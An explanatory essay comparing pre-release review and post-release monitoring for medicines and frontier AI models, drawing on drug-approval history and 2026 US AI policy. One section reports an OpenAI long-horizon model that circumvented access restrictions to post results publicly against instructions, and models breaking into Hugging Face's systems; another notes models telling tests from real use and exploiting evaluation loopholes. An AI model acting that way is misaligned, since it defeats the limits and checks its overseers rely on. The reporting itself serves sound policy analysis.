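# Monitoring after release as a substitute for review before it: medicines and frontier AI

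## Review before release and monitoring after it

Regulators and manufacturers can check a new product for harm before release, by testing it, and after release, by monitoring what happens to the people who use it. Medicines and frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose systems, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude) go through both kinds of checking, but in very different proportions. Some AI developers argue that monitoring after release can substitute for much of the testing before it. They say that real use reveals problems no prior test would have found, so releasing a model and monitoring it is itself a way to make it safe.

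Bringing a drug to market can take many years. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved suzetrigine, brand name Journavx, for moderate to severe acute pain. Its maker, Vertex Pharmaceuticals, had spent about a decade developing drugs that act on the same target, a channel in the nerves that carry pain signals. Three clinical trials of Vertex's earlier compounds had failed, according to Fierce Pharma's *Vertex scores FDA nod for long-awaited non-opioid pain reliever Journavx*.

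No federal rule in the United States sets how long a developer must test a new chatbot. The official timetable that does exist comes from a presidential order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* in the Federal Register (2026), which invites developers to give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" get them. A draft had allowed 90 days, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The FDA also has 30 days to decide whether a company may start giving a new compound to its first volunteers.

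### How a medicine reaches patients

Trials in people follow laboratory and animal work, and they come in numbered phases. The FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, gives these typical figures:

| Phase | People | Length | What researchers want to know | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20 to 100 | Several months | How much the body tolerates, and the acute side effects | About 70% |
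| II | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Early signs of benefit, more side effects | About 33% |
| III | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Whether the drug benefits a specific population; most of the safety data | 25–30% |
| IV | Several thousand | After approval | What shows up in wider use | n/a |

Multiplying these shares together shows that, of every hundred drugs that enter phase I, about 23 reach phase III and six or seven get beyond it. Approval is a pre-release gate, a review that a product must pass before release and has a real possibility of failing. But most drugs that drop out do so before the agency rules on them. A developer needs adequate data from two large controlled trials before it can apply, and most developers discover while trying to produce those data that their drug isn't worth an application.

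Suzetrigine followed the pattern. The review *Suzetrigine, a NaV1.8 Inhibitor as a Novel Approach for Pain Therapy* describes how researchers gave it to healthy volunteers alongside other medicines, including an antibiotic and a sedative, to look for interactions. The phase II trials compared several doses with a placebo for 48 hours after surgery, and only the highest dose clearly did better, according to another review, *Beyond Opioids*. Phase III, which also measured pain over 48 hours, enrolled 1,118 people after a tummy tuck and 1,073 after bunion surgery, according to a third review, *Suzetrigine*. A further 256 patients took the drug for up to 14 days in a study with no comparison group. Meara (2024), in *FDA Accepts NDA for Suzetrigine to Treat Moderate, Severe Acute Pain*, reported that the FDA had accepted the application by July 2024 and set itself a deadline of 30 January 2025.

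The late-stage evidence for suzetrigine came from about 2,400 people. Many of them received a placebo or an opioid instead, and nobody in these three studies took suzetrigine for longer than two weeks. AJMC (2025) noted at the time of approval that the drug's long-term safety remained uncertain and that monitoring would have to continue. The short trials are understandable because the drug is for short-term pain, but they show that even a demanding review can end in approval while some questions are still unanswered.

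Those questions are left to post-release monitoring, which means any organised watch for harm once a product is in use. It is called post-market surveillance for regulated products and, for medicines specifically, pharmacovigilance, which covers collecting, analysing and acting on reports of suspected adverse effects. A phase IV study is any study done after approval, whether the regulator required it, the maker promised it or a researcher chose to do it. Such a planned study is quite different from a stream of reports from doctors, although the Merck Manual treats phase IV and pharmacovigilance as the same thing.

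*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes how entries in a US database of vaccine side effects helped to reveal that COVID-19 vaccination could cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Such reports can amount to a signal, which is evidence that a product may cause a harm, strong enough to call for investigation. A signal does not establish that the product caused the harm. Myocarditis also occurs in unvaccinated people, so investigators need the background rate, which is how often the harm occurs among comparable people who do not use the product. The finding about myocarditis led to a warning and to new dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17.

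When a released product causes harm, two delays matter. The detection delay runs from release until somebody recognises that the product causes the harm, and the response delay runs from then until exposure stops. Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller, was withdrawn five years after its approval.

### How an AI model reaches users

AI models don't go through numbered phases, and a developer can skip steps or take them in a different order. The steps differ in how much the developer can see and how much it can still correct.

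Developers usually start using a model inside the company, for example to write code or run experiments. This is called internal deployment, and it can happen before a public release or without one. The developer can log everything, retrain the model or switch it off. Medicine has no real counterpart, because a drug company may not give its staff an unapproved compound for everyday use. The June 2026 order does not limit internal deployment, and its 30 days count back from when outside partners get access.

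The developer may next give the model to a limited group of testers. In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, announced that it was restricting its Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit security holes in software. Selected organisations got access through an early-access programme called Project Glasswing. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the programme has since grown. At this step the developer knows who every user is, can attach conditions and can cut anyone off. This somewhat resembles an early clinical trial, but an early-access programme doesn't need a protocol or a comparison group. Testers use the model for their own purposes and report what they happen to notice.

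Most people use AI through hosted models, which run on servers the developer controls, either in an app or in other companies' products that send requests to the model. The developer can log use, add a filter overnight, give every user a repaired version at once, or shut the service down, whereas a drug maker cannot change pills that patients already have at home. Server logs record what the user typed and what the model answered, but not what the user then did or who was hurt. When people use the model through another company's product, the developer may know almost nothing about them. Privacy commitments can further limit what the developer sees.

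A developer has almost no way to monitor or correct an open-weight model after release. It publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, and anyone can then copy, alter and run the model. The developer may be able to count downloads, but it cannot see what people do with their copies, repair those copies or recall them.

In a staged release, a developer widens access in steps and decides at each step whether to widen it further. Iterative deployment is OpenAI's name for releasing successive models and using what it learns from their use to make the next ones safer. It differs from staged release because a company could do it for years without ever holding a model back.

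In the United States, developers can for now largely decide for themselves whether to hold back a model. Anthropic, for example, both assessed Mythos Preview and decided to restrict it. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so the 30-day window allows for review but does not make release depend on government approval. Outsiders cannot easily judge even that review, because as of September 2026 the White House had still not published the testing framework it finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

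### Three claims in the word "substitute"

The claim that monitoring can substitute for review may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The strongest claim is that monitoring can fully replace review before release, so that nobody with the power to block a product examines it first. For this to be safe, monitoring would have to find every serious harm in time, including harms that a quick, simple test would have exposed before release. The myocarditis case does not support this claim. Reporting identified a side effect of a vaccine that had already passed trials, and the reports don't show what those trials had kept off the market.

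A more modest claim is that more monitoring after release justifies less review before it. Drug regulators do something similar in accelerated approval, where they accept an early indicator of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour rather than longer life, on condition that later trials confirm the benefit. A developer that drops a test should be able to show that monitoring will catch the harms the test would have caught. If a company stops testing whether its chatbot could help someone build a biological weapon and starts tracking how often the chatbot invents legal citations, the added monitoring does nothing to make up for the dropped test.

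Another claim is that release is provisional and its continuation depends on the results of monitoring. This leaves open how much review comes before release. A regulator could require full phase III trials and still let an approval lapse unless the evidence from use was good. Provisional release requires someone with the power to end it, a product that can actually be withdrawn, and a rule for whether the product stays on the market if the promised evidence never arrives. Accelerated approval is provisional in this way, because it depends on unfinished trials, but it also allows release on less evidence. People who cite it as a precedent for AI do not always say which of these features they mean.

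### Why "both are needed" settles little

Hardly anyone in this debate rejects testing or monitoring outright. Weidinger and colleagues write that testing before deployment "must be accompanied by post-deployment monitoring", and that finding a risk early allows cheaper and more comprehensive fixes. Both statements are surely right, but a regulator can't use them to decide whether to ask for two weeks of testing or two years.

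Some rough arithmetic shows why. For a product with a dangerous fault,

expected harm = chance that the fault gets past the gate × people harmed per week × weeks until exposure stops,

where the weeks are the detection delay plus the response delay. Take invented numbers: half of such faults get through, each harms 10 people a week, and the two delays add up to 20 weeks. The expected toll is 100 people. A stricter gate that lets through only a quarter of the faults brings it down to 50, and so does monitoring that halves the delays. Here review and monitoring really are interchangeable, and it makes sense to buy whichever is cheaper.

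If the fault does all its damage in one event in the first week, cutting the delays from 20 weeks to 10 saves nobody, while stricter review before release still halves the harm. If the fault is one that no tester could have found, because it appears only when people combine the product with something else in their lives, stricter review saves nobody and keeps the product from people it would have helped. A sensible regulator would want some testing and some monitoring in each case, but in very different amounts.

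The known weaknesses of AI testing also do not settle whether monitoring after release can replace review before it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) calls the frameworks for anticipating misuse immature, particularly for systems whose capabilities depend on prompting and on the tools connected to them. Advocates of early release will take this as proof that only use can reveal the risks, while sceptics will take it as a reason to hold back a product that nobody yet knows how to examine. The *International AI Safety Report* describes this problem as an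 "evidence dilemma", in which early action can lock in measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

The American proposals of 2026 show how widely policies that combine review and monitoring can differ. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reported that OpenAI called in June for mandatory pre-release testing of the most powerful models by a federal centre, along with independent audits. A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November would give the National Security Agency 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to examine a model. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

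Anthropic's draft bill also requires testing before release and incident reports after it. But the government could block a model only by going to a federal judge, and only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Both bills combine testing with government oversight, but they differ over who has to wait and who has the burden of proof while evidence is lacking.

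There are broadly three positions. The first is to release early and learn from use. The second is to make developers prove safety before release. The third is to base the amount of review on what monitoring can catch and undo, so that less review is needed for harms that appear quickly and end when the product is withdrawn. Their supporters disagree about how much testing misses, how fast monitoring detects harm, whether companies carry out their duties after release, whether anyone can recall the product, and how much damage occurs before anyone can act on what monitoring finds.

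## The case for releasing early and learning from use

People who favour early release don't have to claim that testing is useless. Their argument, much of which comes from OpenAI's own publications, runs roughly like this:

1. The harm a model does depends on who uses it and for what, so nobody can foresee all of it.
2. Real use reveals harms that the developer did not foresee.
3. Each model is only somewhat more capable than the last, so lessons from one help to make the next one safe.
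4. People and institutions adapt to AI by living with it, and they adapt better in small steps.
5. Holding back a useful product also hurts people, and some of them may die waiting.

Drug regulators monitor medicines after approval because they accept that use reveals unforeseen harms. OpenAI's argument for releasing early starts from the same point, but it also depends on the claims about small steps, adaptation and the downsides of waiting.

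### What people did with GPT-3

In June 2020 OpenAI began giving developers and researchers access to GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, through an interface to its own servers. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had designed its rules and detection tools around the risks it expected, with particular attention to influence operations, which spread misleading political content on a large scale. The company then caught and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including producing spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.

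A laboratory test would miss the medical spam because a paragraph praising a food supplement looks like ordinary advertising copy. It does harm when somebody sends it to thousands of sick people and the supplement doesn't work, and a tester who reads only the paragraph cannot know either fact.

OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's output because people in earlier influence operations had written long misleading texts by hand. A pilot study of longer texts then showed that the cap had little effect on how often users broke the rules. OpenAI came to believe that short posts drawing attention to misleading content could be the greater risk. This is the best evidence for early release in the 2022 account, because the company had built a safeguard on a specific prediction and learned from use that the prediction was wrong.

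The medical spam is weaker evidence than it appears. OpenAI reported that such spam had featured less prominently than influence operations in its initial risk assessments. It published no counts, so readers cannot conclude that spam was more common than disinformation, let alone more harmful. A company can also report only the misuse it detects, and competent propagandists try harder than spammers to avoid detection. OpenAI itself asked what kinds of incident it might still be missing.

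OpenAI released GPT-3 gradually, starting with a private beta for a small number of users. It reviewed what customers planned to do with the model, limited how much they could use it, and ended the waiting list only once it was more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse. It could stop those hundreds of actors because they were using its servers. OpenAI cautioned in footnotes that the lessons applied mostly to models released in this way, and that some models would benefit more than others from study before deployment.

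OpenAI used some of what it learned to improve its testing. Existing academic tests often didn't match the misuse it was seeing. Some covered only a narrow problem, such as gender bias about occupations, and others used multiple-choice questions, although real users ask for free text. So the company built its own measures of toxic output and software for detecting banned content, and used both to improve the training data for its models. In this case monitoring improved the checks done before release, which is a good reason to monitor but doesn't justify reducing those checks.

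### Whether the lessons carry over

In early 2025 OpenAI generalized from this experience in *How we think about safety and alignment*, which contrasts two views of how artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work. In a "discontinuous world", AGI arrives in a single leap, and developers can prepare only by practicing on today's much weaker systems, treating them with outsized caution. In a "continuous world", AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI wrote that it had moved from the first view to the second, in which "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

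The case for early release depends heavily on whether lessons from one model apply to the next. Suppose, using invented numbers, that releasing one model early harms 30 people and teaches its developer how to prevent 100 cases of harm from the next model. If no test could have taught the same lesson with less harm, then by this crude count the release is justified when the lesson has a better than 30% chance of still applying. If the first model harms 300 people instead, the release does more harm than it prevents even if the lesson is certain to apply.

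OpenAI allowed for such cases. If a future model's risks became unacceptable relative to its benefits, the company would probably test it in secure, controlled settings. It might then deploy the model only in constrained environments, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the AI had developed instead of the AI itself. Before publishing a model's weights, a developer should consider how a malicious party could modify them. OpenAI also called insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones. These are large exceptions, and the company relied on its own Preparedness Framework, the internal rules it uses to assess severe risks, to guide the hard trade-offs.

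OpenAI started a dispute by citing GPT-2 as an example of outdated caution. The model, introduced in February 2019, could write a few coherent paragraphs before drifting into nonsense. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, recounts that OpenAI withheld the full model for fear of misuse and gave a few news outlets a limited demonstration. Many academics thought the fears were overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI later released a partial version, then the full model some months after that.

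Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI during the GPT-2 release and later headed its policy research, objected that the company had got its own history wrong. He said that OpenAI had released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each step, entirely consistent with iterative deployment, and that nobody had based the caution on a belief in sudden leaps. He worried that the company's new version set up a burden of proof under which it would "just keep shipping" unless it had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Brundage does not oppose learning from use, since he is the first named author of OpenAI's 2022 account of GPT-3.

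If Brundage is right, GPT-2 is a precedent for staged release, and the caution was not a mistake just because nothing terrible happened. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, similarly argues that the worries look silly in hindsight, but that OpenAI was testing whether they were justified while it could still stop. However, it could withhold only the versions it had not yet published.

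The more serious objection is that capability sometimes jumps. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases often and changes little each time, and that some of OpenAI's systems could differ significantly from their predecessors. thezvi supports early release for the time being, with proper precautions, but counts GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 among the plausible jumps so far. He expects that greater capability may stop safety methods from working at about the same time as it makes failures far more dangerous. Lessons from earlier releases would then be out of date when a developer most needed them.

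OpenAI's leaders have since written about AI progress in ways that fit poorly with the idea of small steps. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that the company's GPT-6 Astra model, released that September, was being heralded as a "generational leap". Three days after the release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the essay *An Alien Mind* (2026). A passage reproduced on the company's forum, under the title *Jakub Pachocki, Chief Scientist at OpenAI*, predicts "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude" in the next few years if development continues on its current path. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It gave the "emergent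 complexity at each new level of AI capability" as one reason such documentation is hard to make rigorous.

None of this fully refutes continuity, since models can still come in a series when the steps between them are large. Some lessons probably carry over better than others. A developer that has learned to log use and cut off abusers can do the same with its next hosted model, but a finding about how one model behaves may not be true of the next.

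### Faults that appeared in limited use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. The company gave some of its staff monitored access to the model and saw failures that its existing tests had not caught. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a security restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only on an internal messaging service, but it spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access and then posted them publicly.

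OpenAI paused access, turned the observed failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to something nobody would have approved. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it reported no serious circumvention. These are the company's own judgements, and it published no rates.

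OpenAI concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The experience is good evidence that real use reveals faults that tests miss, but it is weak support for public release, because no member of the public had used the model. OpenAI found the faults with a limited group of users whose sessions it could watch and whose access it could cut off, and it fixed them before widening access. One could equally call this another stage of pre-release testing.

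Even this use was not completely reversible. OpenAI quickly withdrew the public post, which concerned a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, but other contestants had already seen it, and several later record-setting entries cited it. The post revealed a useful training technique and apparently harmed nobody, but if it had contained a stolen password, OpenAI could not have undone that disclosure either. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that keeping a model inside the company does not guarantee containment, and describes how models under internal evaluation broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

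The best reply from supporters of wider release is that limited internal use is unlikely to reveal how outsiders will misuse a model. Watching colleagues at work can reveal that a model ignores instructions, but an AI company's employees are unlikely to use its models to sell fake cures. A developer needs some contact with spammers to learn what they will do with a model. The GPT-3 account suggests that a hosted service with a growing user base can provide that contact. The account does not separate what OpenAI learned during the private beta from what it learned later, so it can't show how much the widest release added.

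OpenAI's stated practice has since moved towards staged release, in smaller steps. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's path into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires the company to conduct its own safety review before each advance. OpenAI concedes that the new requirements slow releases, and cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it has held back.

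David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, thinks the company's approach is still wrong. He resigned and wrote in The Atlantic that iterative deployment "guarantees periodic failures", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. A supporter of early release could agree, since developers learn from failures, but disagree with Robinson about how bad those failures will be. OpenAI responded that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

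### What waiting costs

If a developer can find many faults through small-scale use, the case for wider release rests mainly on what the public gains. OpenAI argues that steady improvement helps people adapt, because they can experience and understand slightly better systems as they arrive. This is plausible, as a school can hardly plan for chatbots that no teacher has seen. But the company offers no measure of whether society is adapting fast enough, and in 2022 it admitted that it lacked a good understanding of its models' net economic effects.

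Release can also shorten the time people have to adapt. thezvi describes ChatGPT as the starting gun for a huge increase in spending on AI. If he is right, its release gave the public practice with one system but less time to prepare for the next. Release also raises a question of consent. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI's risks to humanity, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public". Unlike volunteers in a drug trial, people who receive AI-written medical spam have not agreed to take part.

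The other supposed gain is that people get the benefits sooner, and supporters point to the history of medicines. Critics of the FDA use the term "drug lag" for the delay between a drug's approval in other countries and its approval in America. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay written after a White House adviser suggested that AI models might have to be "proven safe" like drugs, uses beta blockers as its main example. These drugs treat high blood pressure and heart conditions. According to the essay, the FDA approved the beta blocker propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay cites an estimate by unnamed experts that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths each year.

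The essay's claim of thousands of deaths a year is not absurd, but readers can't judge it without seeing the assumptions, and the essay gives neither a calculation nor a study. The number depends on how many patients would have taken the drug and how much it would have cut their risk. If 500,000 more people had taken it and it had prevented one death a year for every 200 of them, the delay would have led to 2,500 deaths a year. With half as many patients and half the benefit per patient, the figure would be 625.

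Its figures are also hard to reconcile. It estimates that FDA delays of all kinds cost tens of thousands of lives per decade. Thousands of deaths a year from late beta blockers would add up to tens of thousands per decade, leaving few deaths to attribute to delays of all other drugs. In addition, propranolol was already on the American market between 1968 and 1978, and doctors in the United States may prescribe an approved drug for conditions that its label does not cover. Some patients with high blood pressure or angina could therefore have received it before 1978, and an estimate that treats all such patients as untreated would be too high.

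Hindsight is a bigger problem. Every year of delay looks like pure loss because propranolol turned out to work. Most drugs that enter phase III never get beyond it, so an agency that approved drugs sooner on less evidence would also have approved some that didn't work or did harm. An estimate of deaths from delay has to subtract the deaths those approvals would have caused. A comparison with Europe also measures only how much slower one country was than others, not what would have happened without any review.

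The essay also cites the 10 to 15 years a typical drug takes from discovery to registration as an example of how long delays can be. Most of that time is spent finding and testing the drug. The FDA ruled on suzetrigine about six months after accepting the application, although its evidence requirements also account for some of the earlier years.

Still, the basic complaint is sound. The public blames a regulator for deaths from a drug it approved, but seldom for deaths among people waiting for a drug to be approved, which the essay calls the "invisible graveyard". A regulator that ignores deaths from delay will tend to ask for too much testing. An AI regulator would tend to do the same if it never counted the illnesses a better model might have helped doctors diagnose.

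The essay argues that delay could do even more harm with AI, because a general-purpose model may help the whole economy and often lasts only 10 to 15 months. A 30-day review would take roughly 7 to 10% of that time. But people waiting for a new model can usually keep using the old one, so they lose only the improvement. If each model is only somewhat better than the last, that loss is modest per user, although it may add up over millions of users. Users lose much more by waiting for a model that is far better, but lessons from the old model are also less likely to apply to it. Supporters of early release therefore can't fully rely on both small improvements between models and large losses from delay.

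The argument avoids this difficulty when the old model is becoming less useful because attackers are improving. Willison (2026) quotes Pachocki's view that the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need to build defences against other AI. Pachocki added that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". OpenAI's paper on cyber defence describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI could help people find and repair security holes before attackers have equally good tools. A hospital that gets the tool a month late may suffer a break-in it could have prevented.

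But a developer can meet defenders' need for early access by giving the model first to the people who protect hospitals and power grids. Releasing it to everyone at once would give it to attackers on the same day as defenders. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* itself accepts early access for defenders as reasonable, and OpenAI argues for speed but also calls for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before deployment.

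## The case for proving safety before release

In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a developers' conference that "gradual iterative deployment" was the best way to address the safety issues of AI. In *Don’t let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, published in The Hill, Moti Mizrahi, a philosopher at the Florida Institute of Technology, imagined a drug company, XPharma, making a similar argument. XPharma sells a drug with known safety issues and wants people to start taking it now, to get a feel for what the world will be like as such drugs become more effective. Mizrahi wrote that nobody would take that argument seriously.

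Mizrahi goes too far when he calls Altman's phrase "utterly empty as a safety measure". OpenAI did learn from GPT-3's users and changed its safeguards, and XPharma would sound less absurd if it could fix every pill it had already sold, as OpenAI can update a released model. But Mizrahi also complains that the public never agreed to be test subjects and that a company should have to show its product is safe before selling it, and neither complaint depends on whether OpenAI learns from use.

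### Consent and the burden of proof

Mizrahi wants AI companies to try their products on informed volunteers first, as drug companies do. That would help with harms to users, such as a chatbot that makes a depressed teenager worse, but much less with harms to other people. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a study by a research group critical of the big technology companies, distinguishes the users of an AI system, often firms or agencies that buy it, from the people they use it on. A job applicant can't withdraw from a trial of the software that rejects her, and no developer could get consent from everyone a hacker might attack with its model. The closest substitute for their consent is to have somebody independent of the company check the product on their behalf. This is a reason to require independent approval before release, but it doesn't determine how strict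 the requirements should be.

The burden of proof matters most when evidence is thin. Suppose nobody can tell whether a model would help a novice make a nerve agent. The developer can release the model if critics have to prove that it would, but not if the developer has to prove that it wouldn't.

Supporters of review before release also argue that regulators can get evidence most easily while a company still wants approval. According to the AI Now Institute, a regulator's power and a company's incentive to comply are both greatest before the product enters the market. After that, the FDA can do less and has a worse record of successful action. The institute adds that large technology firms often treat fines as a routine expense.

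In a hypothetical case, a model will earn its developer $10 million a day. If a regulator withholds permission to release it until the developer runs a safety study, a 90-day delay would cost the developer $900 million in revenue, so it will probably run the study. Once the model is on sale, a $50 million fine for skipping the same study would cost the developer only five days' revenue.

### Sulfanilamide and thalidomide

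The United States introduced pre-release review of medicines after regulation without it had failed. A 1906 law regulated drug labels but did not require companies to show that a new drug was safe.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, opens with a drug disaster from 1937. That summer Harold Watkins, a chemist at the S.E. Massengill Company, developed a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep infections. The company's laboratory checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody tested it for toxicity. It contained diethylene glycol, a deadly compound used in antifreeze. Massengill shipped 633 crates. About a month later doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths, and an American Medical Association laboratory found the poison. The FDA sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover the remaining 234 gallons, but more than 100 people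 died, including children.

The monitoring was fast: doctors noticed the deaths within weeks, and the government assigned almost all its available staff to the response. An even faster response would have saved some of the victims, but a basic toxicity test before release would have saved all of them. The case for review before release is strongest here because the test was cheap and the harm was severe. That doesn't by itself justify requiring years of trials.

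Congress responded with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. But if the FDA didn't object within 60 days, the drug could go on sale. The agency also had no power to require evidence that the drug worked.

Thalidomide tested that arrangement. A German company began selling the drug as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. When an American firm applied to sell it in 1960, the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the evidence of safety was weak. She repeatedly returned the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. Early in 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal from a doctor whose patients had suffered nerve damage after long use of the drug, and she asked the firm for more data. Late that year doctors in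 Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. The German maker withdrew it, and the American firm dropped its application in March 1962.

Kelsey deserves her fame for keeping thalidomide off the American market, but it was doctors in other countries, where people were already taking the drug, who discovered that it caused birth defects. If every country had waited as the United States did, nobody would have had those doctors' reports, and Kelsey might eventually have run out of objections. The American review also didn't keep the drug from everyone. The American firm had given samples to more than 1,000 doctors while it waited for approval, and *Certified Safe* cites 17 abnormal births in the United States.

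An AI regulator could not count on the same help, because a developer can open a hosted model to much of the world at once, and there may be no earlier users abroad to learn from. If all governments adopted the same requirement before release, they would need another source of evidence from use, such as a limited release to people whose use is monitored.

The Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962 lengthened the FDA's review to 180 days and required trials of effectiveness as well as safety. They also ended the automatic approval of drugs to which the FDA had not objected, so a company now needed the agency's explicit approval. The effectiveness requirement would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked as a sedative.

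### What approval would require of an AI developer

The AI Now Institute thinks FDA-style review suits particular applications best, though it takes no position on whether AI needs its own agency. It would borrow the FDA's end points, the measurable outcomes that the agency and a drug's maker agree to use in deciding whether the drug has worked. The maker of a tool that sorts emergency patients might have to show how many heart attacks the tool misses compared with an experienced nurse, and whether patients do any better because of it.

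The institute asks at a minimum for documentation of the underlying general-purpose model, including its training data, so that others can evaluate what they build on it. It does not accept red-teaming, in which people attack a product to find its weaknesses, as a substitute for review, because the company picks the measures itself and never has to show that the product works.

*Certified Safe* starts much earlier. It adapts the process by which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, and applies it to any model whose training will use more than a set amount of computing power:

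1. Before training, the developer applies for authorization. It describes the model, gives a timetable, forecasts how the model's capabilities will grow, and has its security measures verified.
2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the regulator lists specific requirements for release and the developer plans experiments to meet each of them.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results against the list.
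4. If the model passes, the regulator sets the conditions for legal use and the safety measures that must continue after release.

The early start matters because a model can do harm before its release. A review required only before public release would not have covered the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems, since OpenAI was still evaluating them internally. Authorization before training could have set security conditions for those internal evaluations. But *Certified Safe* says developers might still use unapproved models internally, and counts this among the main obstacles to its plan.

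*Certified Safe* offers American commercial aviation as evidence that approval works, citing two deaths between 2010 and 2024, with over ten million flights a year. This gives certification too much credit, because airlines also owe their safety to decades of crash investigation, which is monitoring after release. The figure also excludes the 346 people who died abroad in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified.

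Daniel Carpenter, who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the idea of an "FDA for AI" in a 2024 paper. They define approval regulation as a licence that depends at least partly on a required minimum of experiments. They argue that a simple copy of the drug system would fit frontier AI badly because it is hard to say what the product is, nobody can reliably estimate the probability of some harms, and several companies may share the work of building and running a model. They expect better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation to ease some of these problems.

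### The White House changes course

On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was studying a possible order on AI models that create security vulnerabilities. Such models would be released only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The administration was considering the order because of concern about Anthropic's Mythos.

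Unlike drug approval, the draft that followed was voluntary and expressly ruled out a licence, according to *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026). President Trump still called off the signing on 21 May, the day of the ceremony, saying the order "could have been a blocker".

Trump signed a version on 2 June, with the review window cut from 90 days to 30. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, and lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The voluntary review applies only to these models. Because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the scheme. The order also sets no pass mark. Just Security points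 out that Trump would have needed authority from an existing statute or a new one to create a compulsory licence.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a power the administration already claimed and imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño 2026) reports that Anthropic found this restriction so hard to enforce that it shut the models down. The shutdown lasted 19 days. Two weeks after the controls took effect, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad release on 8 July.

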